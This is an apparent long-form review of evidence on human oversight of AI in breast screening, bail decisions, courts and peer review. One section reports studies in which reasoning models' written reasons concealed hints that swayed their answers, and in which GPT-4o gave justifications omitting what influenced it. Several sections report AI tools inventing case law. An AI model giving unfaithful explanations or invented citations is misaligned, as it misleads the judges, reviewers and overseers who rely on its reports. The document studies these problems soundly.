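*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial of 105,915 women. Interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not prove that AI reduced missed cancers, but it met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

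An earlier analysis of the same trial reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that nobody has measured the effect on deaths or on overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI support detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment some women did not need.

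MASAI tested a procedure in which radiologists still read every image, but other studies have compared radiologists with AI alone. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, and raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers also ran the system at 12 working clinics without letting it affect care, and had to reset the score at which it raised an alarm because the incoming cases differed from the earlier data.

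A new version of a program can also change its results. *Performance across different versions* found that one version of the software in MASAI's product line gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. This improvement also changes which images get a second reader. Hospitals can also adopt a system before anyone independent has tested it. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction program that hundreds of American hospitals were using when outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors were unlikely to notice because they saw one alert at a time.

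### A risk score in two court systems

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's could cut jailing in New York by 41.9% without increasing crime. But courts mostly give such algorithms' predictions to judges as advice, and judges may misuse even accurate predictions.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested how the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a person's age and criminal record, affects a judge's decisions. The score estimates the risk that someone released before trial will miss court or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns it into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed the first data and found little overall effect on the judge's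 decisions. It also found some evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether the score made the decisions more accurate. Bail data don't show what defendants would have done under the other decision, but random assignment fills part of this gap. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The judge releases 600 of those 800 without the score and 620 with it, so needless bail falls from 200 cases to 180. The researchers can observe the 600 and the 620. They don't need to know the 800, because random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they compare them.

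In 1,891 cases, the judge disagreed with the recommendation about 30% of the time without seeing it and 25% after seeing it. The advice therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Automatically following either the score or the recommendations of Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for people who were not white. These were interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Llama 3 is far behind current models. Still, the result suggests that algorithms do not always outperform judges or improve their decisions.

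*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger trial of the same score in Utah, covering 9,855 cases in which judges set bail from paper files, without a hearing. In Dane County the score was harsher than the judge, but in Utah the judges were much harsher than the score. They required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score and in 46.1% when they did. They released someone against its advice in only about 5% of cases.

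Whether this greater leniency was an improvement depends on what bail achieves. Bail prevents a crime only when a defendant would offend without it but not with it. It may also cause crime, for instance if a person loses a job while in jail. A risk score predicts only what happens without bail, so it cannot identify the people whom bail would stop from offending. Imai and colleagues calculated the value of the decisions under many assumptions about the harm done by bail, by crime and by needless restrictions. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the better the decisions made with the score looked. Under some other assumptions, the comparison was unclear or favoured judges deciding without the score. The data cannot show which assumptions are right, so a court system that uses the score has to choose among them and, if Pamuk is right, defend its choice in public.

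### Professionals who receive advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that performs better than they do. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small and the model is now several generations old, but a stronger model would not necessarily help more. Much of its advantage would still be lost if doctors could not tell when to accept its answers.

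In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as more independent of their own reading than they were, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

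People seem capable of both giving advice too little weight and the opposite error, automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in government in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on it, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants in a further experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made Dutch officials wary of discrimination.

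Sánchez reports a similar comparison in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So the problem may be more a general difficulty in judging advice than a special trust in AI. AI could still make the problem worse, because one faulty system may advise thousands of people.

### How a review fails

An official with eight hours to review 40 benefit decisions has 12 minutes for each. If an AI system has made a recommendation in every case and is right 95% of the time, on average two recommendations will be wrong, and she won't know which. To be sure of finding every error, she would have to decide all 40 cases again, which would remove most of the reason for using the system. She will probably look for obvious mistakes instead. That works for an invented date of birth, but a plausible misreading of someone's circumstances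 looks much like a correct reading until somebody goes back to the documents.

She also sees the recommendation before she has formed her own view, and tends to reason from it. A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows how strong this anchoring can be. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Nobody's health was at stake, and real systems make far fewer errors. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but reviewers who almost never see one may also be less prepared to notice it.

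An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking experiment, ten British screening readers working alone caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% when they could see that the AI had marked nothing. An official whose system marks suspicious claims may likewise look less carefully at the unmarked ones.

Even an official who checks every file may repeat the AI's mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading medical report, her agreement adds little evidence that the decision is right, as the earlier arithmetic on shared errors showed. She may also make the mistake that Agarwal and colleagues found, treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, and become more certain.

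An official who suspects an error still has a reason to follow the system. If she overrides it and is wrong, the file will show that she ignored a warning, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can say that she relied on an approved tool. Employers add to this pressure when they ask for written reasons only for overrides. In medicine the legal risks are less one-sided. Sánchez argues that a doctor might be liable for following a bad recommendation or for rejecting a good one, and cites an opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and says that "the system said so" is not enough. Officials could be asked to do the same, so that they have to explain agreeing with the system as fully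 as overriding it.

Training does not reliably solve these problems. In another trial reviewed by Sánchez, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received either sound advice or advice with serious errors planted in it. Those who received the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

### Oversight rules, and designs that help

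Laws and official guidance often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also give governments a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise seem too unreliable or unfair, because a human is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker who missed the error takes the blame, and less of it reaches the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it. Survey participants were willing to accept even a brief review, which risks human-washing, and this suggests that oversight policies would often reassure the public too.

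Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the tool goes into use.

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people can oversee AI. In MASAI, people gave more attention to the images the program rated riskiest, and a person still read every image. ScreenTrustCAD also tested a design in which the AI acted as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had seen anything wrong. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than the usual two readers. The design avoids anchoring at the first reading because the radiologists form their views before they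 see the AI's result. The conference also handles disagreements with the AI, so no radiologist has to overrule it alone.

Sánchez suggests another reason AI helps more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. If it is correct, courts will also find it easier to use a program that points out a contradiction between two witness statements than one that recommends a verdict.

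These successes support Green's proposal as much as they answer his criticism. Researchers tested particular designs and showed that they worked, whereas a general rule that "a human must review the output" would have permitted the bad designs too. A court could copy the third-reader design by having judges write down a provisional decision before they open the AI's recommendation. The court would still need to test the design in its own setting, because judges have no equivalent of a biopsy to settle a disagreement.

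### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch errors only while they remain good at the task themselves. Early evidence from colonoscopy suggests that they may not, although AI helps doctors during the procedure by highlighting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

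In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between patients.

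This study was not randomised, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded. The doctors may also have been less attentive for a while without losing any lasting ability. If the effect is real, a hospital could still get better results overall while the AI is running, since the gain with AI in the trial was larger than the loss without it in Poland. But its doctors would be less able to catch the AI's mistakes and would provide worse care when the system failed. Courts and regulators know even less about whether this is happening to them, because they do not measure how well their staff decide without help. They could find out by having staff decide a sample of cases unaided each year and comparing the results.

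### Whether written reasons explain the answer

A reviewer who lacks time to redo the work may read the AI's explanation instead. Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. This text often makes the answer more accurate, but it may not be faithful, the term researchers use for an explanation that describes how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues add that users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

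Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models gave other reasons for the new answer. Both models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

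In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the case of the sympathetic defendant according to five legal philosophies. It had correctly predicted that judges who held these philosophies would disagree, but it upheld the conviction every time and changed only the justification. When told to decide as a legal realist, it wrote that practical and moral considerations supported the result that the formal law already required. When asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar would, it gave answers that varied with the defendant's character, but its reasons never mentioned this.

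The human judges never mentioned sympathy in their reasons either, although it apparently swayed them, and three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. People's explanations are therefore a poor standard to hold AI to. Courts have long managed with such explanations because a written judgment offers an argument that an appeal court can test, whether or not that argument is what persuaded the judge. But a judgment also serves as evidence of how the judge decided, and for that purpose it has to reflect the judge's actual reasoning.

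An AI's written reasons can be useful as an argument. If a judge reads the cited cases and finds that they support the conclusion, how the model reached it hardly matters. But those reasons cannot reassure a defendant who fears that the model treated him differently because of his nationality, since a model that did so might well give the same explanation. Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models to explain themselves at all, because the explanations encourage unwarranted trust. That seems excessive when someone will check the argument, but reasonable when people will only skim it.

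Experiments are better at detecting hidden influences. Spamann and Klöhn discovered the effect of sympathy by changing the defendant while keeping the legal question the same. An institution can test an AI system the same way before using it on a real case, by changing a name, an accent in a transcript or a postcode. This method reveals only the influences that someone thinks to test.

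## Observed use in courts

How much these weaknesses matter in practice depends on how much judges already rely on AI. The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges conducted in December 2025. It randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 answered.

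About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. They preferred AI built into legal databases to general chatbots. About 38% had used the AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database, and 29% had used ChatGPT. The table lists the main tasks reported by the 110 judges who answered a question about them.

| What the judge uses AI for | Share of judges |
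|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, talks and other texts not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Most of this is search help, the lowest level of reliance. Two judges said they used AI to "make decisions", a phrase the questionnaire did not define. Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, but then said they did not use AI in their work. They may not think of a feature inside a familiar database as AI.

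Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves. Staff in 40% of chambers used it for research, though several judges did not know what their staff did. A third of judges permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. Judges who described their policies differently could have similar rules. One who "permitted and encouraged" AI did not let it write any part of an order, while one who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. Another judge's clerk had asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

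Nearly four in five of the judges in the sample did not reply. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Of those who replied, 69 had used AI. Without the assumption, the share of the whole sample that had used it could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the bias could run either way, since enthusiasts may be more likely to reply and judges who use AI secretly may be less likely to. The survey is good evidence that many judges use AI, mostly for research and not very often. It cannot establish that most judges do, and it provides almost no evidence about appeals courts, from which only six judges replied. Use has probably grown in the year since the survey.

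### Where British judges draw the line

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three focus groups with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. Twelve judges are too few to show how common a view is, but they explained their reasons at more length than a questionnaire allows.

Judges at each level seem to have kept for themselves the work they considered central to their role. The Supreme Court judges were most protective of their writing. Most said that they write their judgments themselves and use an assistant's research only to find cases and documents, which they then read. They were less attached to setting out the facts, which a lower court has already established. One judge called that task "extremely tedious" on appeal, but added that judges hearing a case for the first time could not rely on AI for the facts, which may depend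 on who is telling the truth. A judge who mostly hears such cases agreed, and described finding the facts as the main part of the job.

The stakes of a case also mattered to the judges. One could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool settling a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not sending someone to prison or taking children into care. Another thought people might insist that a human decide whether to remove a child, even if AI would decide better. Several judges valued hearings because losing parties can accept defeat more easily after a person has listened to them. But one of these judges thought attitudes might change after AI had spent 15 years making other kinds of decision.

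The Supreme Court judges also objected that an algorithm would offer only one line of reasoning, whereas difficult appeals go to panels of judges, who often disagree. A court could get more arguments by consulting several AI models or asking one model to argue both sides, but models trained on similar material may still make the same mistakes.

### AI-written text in published opinions

Surveys and focus groups show only what judges choose to report. Software that detects AI writing could in principle check their published opinions, but it works badly on legal texts, which use a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

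The Stanford researchers improved on this by calibrating detectors with two kinds of filing. Some contained invented citations, so AI had almost certainly helped to write them, and others dated from before ChatGPT. More than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI-assisted drafting, compared with almost none in 2022.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for judges' opinions. Researchers would have few confirmed examples for calibrating a detector, and judges often take wording from the parties' filings, so AI text in an opinion may have come from a lawyer. Even a perfect detector could not show whether the chatbot had tidied the reasoning or supplied it, which was Zacchino's question about the Esquel judgment. A court can find out more by recording when and how its judges use AI, as Río Negro's apparently does.

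### Errors in judges' own decisions

In 2025 two American district judges withdrew orders that contained errors, and both later acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft them, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew his opinion after a lawyer for the company wrote to him that it contained invented quotations and misreported the results of several cases. Henry Wingate's order on Mississippi's diversity law named people who had never been parties to the case. After the state's lawyers noticed, Wingate replaced the order but at first refused to explain the errors.

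The public learned the cause in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley questioned both judges. Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Wingate blamed a clerk's use of Perplexity. Both said their chambers had released the drafts before the usual checks. Neals's chambers already had a rule against AI, but it did not prevent the intern's use of ChatGPT.

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited case law that does not exist. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions, according to *Where’s the source for this?* in National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. Nobody has confirmed that AI was responsible. The episode made Quebec's judges feel more urgency about adopting rules, according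 to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), though rules for future cases will not explain how the judge reached this judgment.

A month later, the same court dealt with the losing side's challenge to an arbitral award that contained AI errors. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had dismissed a claim against the health authority Santé Québec. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that his analysis cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that do not exist, and a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

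According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, Sheehan considered AI riskier when decision-makers use it themselves than when lawyers do. That seems right, because a judge and an opponent can both check a lawyer's work before it affects the result. Courts also have less power to correct an arbitrator's award than a lower court's judgment, because they normally cannot decide the merits of an arbitration again. Sheehan therefore could not simply ask whether the health authority deserved to win without the invented cases, although the appeal court in the fraud case can ask that about its defendants.

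### Counting invented citations

Most documented errors come from the parties. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By June 2026 it held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to an Agence France-Presse report, Zeta's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker's October count of 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In Canada alone, courts had noted misuse of AI in 284 judgments by November, according to Vernier's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

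None of these totals separates judges' orders from parties' filings. Demir says the documented cases include judges' own orders but not how many. Such counts are also likely to miss judges' errors. National points out that the Canadian research captures only what judges and adjudicators catch and write about, and a judge who misses an invented case in his own order will not write about it. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

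In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. To test how AI produces such errors, Demir used multiple-choice questions about what American courts had cited particular cases for. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six language models still chose a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. These were small, cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest current models might do better. But a tool that always finds some support for a proposition is dangerous, because a clerk who checks only that the cited case exists will miss the error.

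### Rules for judges

Quebec's courts adopted common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI in September 2026, with public trust among their stated aims, according to Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The guidelines reserve reasoning and outcome to judges but allow AI to summarise testimony if the summary is purely descriptive and the judge checks it against the source. The full text, Tribunaux québécois' *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, distinguishes restating what a witness said from selecting what is relevant or credible, which only the judge may do. This distinction will be hard to maintain, because a two-page summary of two days' testimony leaves out nearly everything, and choosing what to leave out is partly a decision about relevance.

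The guidelines are recommendations and rely on judges to assess themselves. Judges can use an optional checklist to consider whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This resembles the third-reader design that worked in breast screening. The checklist also covers whether disclosing their use of the tool would harm public trust, but the guidelines do not require disclosure.

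Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal also come under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which are looser in places. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, explains that the second edition, from October 2026, sorts uses into permitted, limited and prohibited. Under this edition, judges may use AI to improve the form of a text they have written, whereas the Quebec guidelines exclude draft judgments from AI editing. Judges may also use AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence if they verify them independently. Quebec's checklist advises against asking AI to assess consistency at all, although a contradiction between two statements is one of the easier findings for a judge to check.

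The Council says that judges generally need not disclose their own use of AI, but it asks courts to be transparent about the systems they deploy. Justice Jill Presser of Ontario also wants courts to tell the public how they will and will not use AI, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). A general statement would meet part of the publicity requirement, but it would not help a litigant who suspects that a chatbot wrote the section rejecting her evidence. Judges have some reason not to disclose their use of AI, since Tomlinson's tribunal experiments suggest that the public thinks less of a hearing when it learns about even modest AI help.

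### Systems that courts and arbitrators control

Some American judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they had no approved AI tool, which leaves them to use commercial products or go without. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure environment, run by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. Courts could then record how well the models perform on the kinds of cases those courts hear, and test the models for hidden bias.

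From December 2025 to March 2026, Quebec's Superior Court gave 22 volunteer judges nine specialised AI assistants for tasks such as editing, translation and finding legal provisions. The assistants were not allowed to draft judgments or interpret the law. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 19 judges answered the final survey. Of these, 89% wanted to keep the tools, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because judges may not report what sways them. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, federal judges did not mention sympathy for the defendant, though it apparently affected their decisions.

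The court's own tests were more informative. Staff put 90 prepared questions to the assistants and found that the one meant to verify citations had itself produced a hallucination (invented material). Partway through the project, an update to the Microsoft platform changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to retest them all. A judge working alone with a commercial chatbot might not have noticed either problem. A test environment would therefore need permanent staff, since a good result for one version would be weak evidence about the next.

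China has gone further in building AI into the courts' own systems. Its "smart courts" give judges software that retrieves similar cases, helps draft documents and, in some places, warns them when a proposed sentence departs from the usual range. The Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place. Judges are formally free to disagree with a warning, but a judge who has to justify every departure to a superior may find it safer to follow the software. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation, would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent AI output from being binding. They would also need to address this kind of pressure, which can make even non-binding advice hard to refuse.

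Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. The parties know about the AI and consent to its use from the start, unlike litigants who discover it in a judgment. But their consent does not improve the human review. The arbitrator reads a finished draft and risks anchoring on it, as any other reviewer would, and because courts have limited power to correct awards, a mistake in the reasoning may stand.

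### Which errors an appeal can catch

In the documented cases, a reader could recognise the errors from the text, and usually had a reason to check. CorMedix's lawyer could look up the quotations, and Mississippi's lawyers knew who the plaintiffs were. Courts could catch many such errors before anyone has to appeal by applying to their own drafts the checks that judges use or have proposed for lawyers' filings. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, told National that he asks lawyers for the full text of the decisions they cite. Justice Fred Myers of Ontario would like the court's filing portal to detect invented citations automatically, according to Law Times.

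Finding invented cases in a judge's order often depends on the losing party. An American judge who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time told Jaitley and colleagues that invented cases in lawyers' filings would probably go unnoticed unless the opposing side pointed them out. A losing party without a lawyer is less likely to find them in a judge's order. Many losing parties also never appeal. If one in ten did, and flawed judgments were no more likely than others to be appealed, even a perfect appeal court would leave nine in ten flawed judgments in place.

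Omissions from AI summaries are harder to catch than false additions. Suppose a judge relies on a summary that leaves out a witness's remark that the street was dark. Nothing in the judgment is false, and an appeal court will notice the gap only if someone compares the judgment with the recording. One judge in the American survey had heard of the opposite error, a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. The parties can spot that more easily because they know who gave evidence.

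An appeal is also unlikely to reveal that a judge saw an AI recommendation, anchored on it and then wrote careful reasons of her own. It cannot easily correct a system's error when every court trusts that system, as happened with the British convictions based on records from the Post Office's Horizon software.

Even when an appeal court finds an error, it may be unable to tell how far AI shaped the decision, as in Esquel. Courts could make this easier by requiring judges to keep their prompts to an AI system and its replies. Judges might object that their deliberations are confidential, but an appeal court could examine the record in private when a party has good reason to suspect a problem.

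## Observed use in peer review, and how AI-written proofs are checked

Scientific journals have no equivalent of an appeal court. A mistake that reviewers miss stays in print until another scientist happens to find it, so the first check matters a great deal. Editors use peer review to select papers, since no journal or conference has room for everything, and authors use it to correct their work. Readers treat it as certification that competent people have examined the paper. A chatbot's review may help the author by pointing out a real error, but it certifies nothing if no competent person has read the paper.

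Human peer review was never very reliable. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about 25% of papers. It also cites a survey of 11,800 researchers, of whom 98% considered peer review essential but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received. The workload has since grown. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them.

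### How much reviewing AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from AI conferences, where papers count as much as journal articles do in other fields. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared how often certain words appeared in reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that a language model had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. The estimate for ICLR 2024, which publishes its reviews, was 10.6%. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies.

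Russo Latona and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, classed at least 15.8% of the same ICLR reviews as AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave a paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs. Borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were also 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. If that effect is real, some papers were accepted because they happened to be assigned a reviewer who used AI.

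By ICLR 2026 the share was much larger. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, had classed 21% of about 76,000 reviews as entirely AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. Liang and colleagues measured text while Pangram counted whole reviews, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the difference in method seems unlikely to explain such a large increase. Biswas and colleagues cite a later Nature report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

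Detectors make mistakes. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram's detector on about 3,000 government documents, and it flagged almost nothing from 2021, before chatbots were common. That suggests few false alarms, although Pangram partly funded the work and government documents are not peer reviews. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that paraphrasing can defeat detectors and that accuracy may drop on unfamiliar kinds of text. A conference can therefore trust the overall percentage more than the result for any one reviewer. As with judges' opinions, a detector cannot show whether a chatbot tidied the reviewer's notes or did the reviewing.

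### AI that advises the reviewer

Conferences have also tried using AI openly. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues tested a system that commented on reviews rather than on papers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, and suggested improvements. Its designers did not let it propose new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers saw its comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

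The trial covered 44,831 reviews and randomly selected half for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly favors the feedback group, because it leaves out 2,692 reviews that the system skipped because it rated them good enough already, and another 829 whose feedback failed automatic quality tests. But even if none of those 3,521 reviewers had revised anything, the revision rate among everyone selected for feedback would have been 22.4%, still more than twice the control group's rate.

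Whether the reviews got better is less certain. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result does not describe the typical review. Authors wrote replies that were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, but Thakkar and colleagues did not ask them for their opinion. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

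This design preserves most of a review's value because the reviewer forms a view before the AI comments, as in the third-reader design for breast screening, and the AI mostly asks her to explain herself. The trial therefore supports using AI as an aid to correction, and there is no sign that AI took over selection.

### AI that writes a review of its own

In 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 AAAI conference received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it did not replace a human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to test calculations, searched for related work, then criticised and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper, using computing credits donated by OpenAI.

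Biswas and colleagues invited authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, and their lead was largest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents thought the AI was more likely than human reviewers to overemphasise minor issues, and somewhat more likely to make technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, and authors liked them more than reviewers did.

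There are two reasons to discount the authors' enthusiasm. They returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, and those who answered may differ from the rest. The AI review also had no score, so unlike the human reviews it could not directly lead to a rejection, and authors may have judged it more kindly for that reason.

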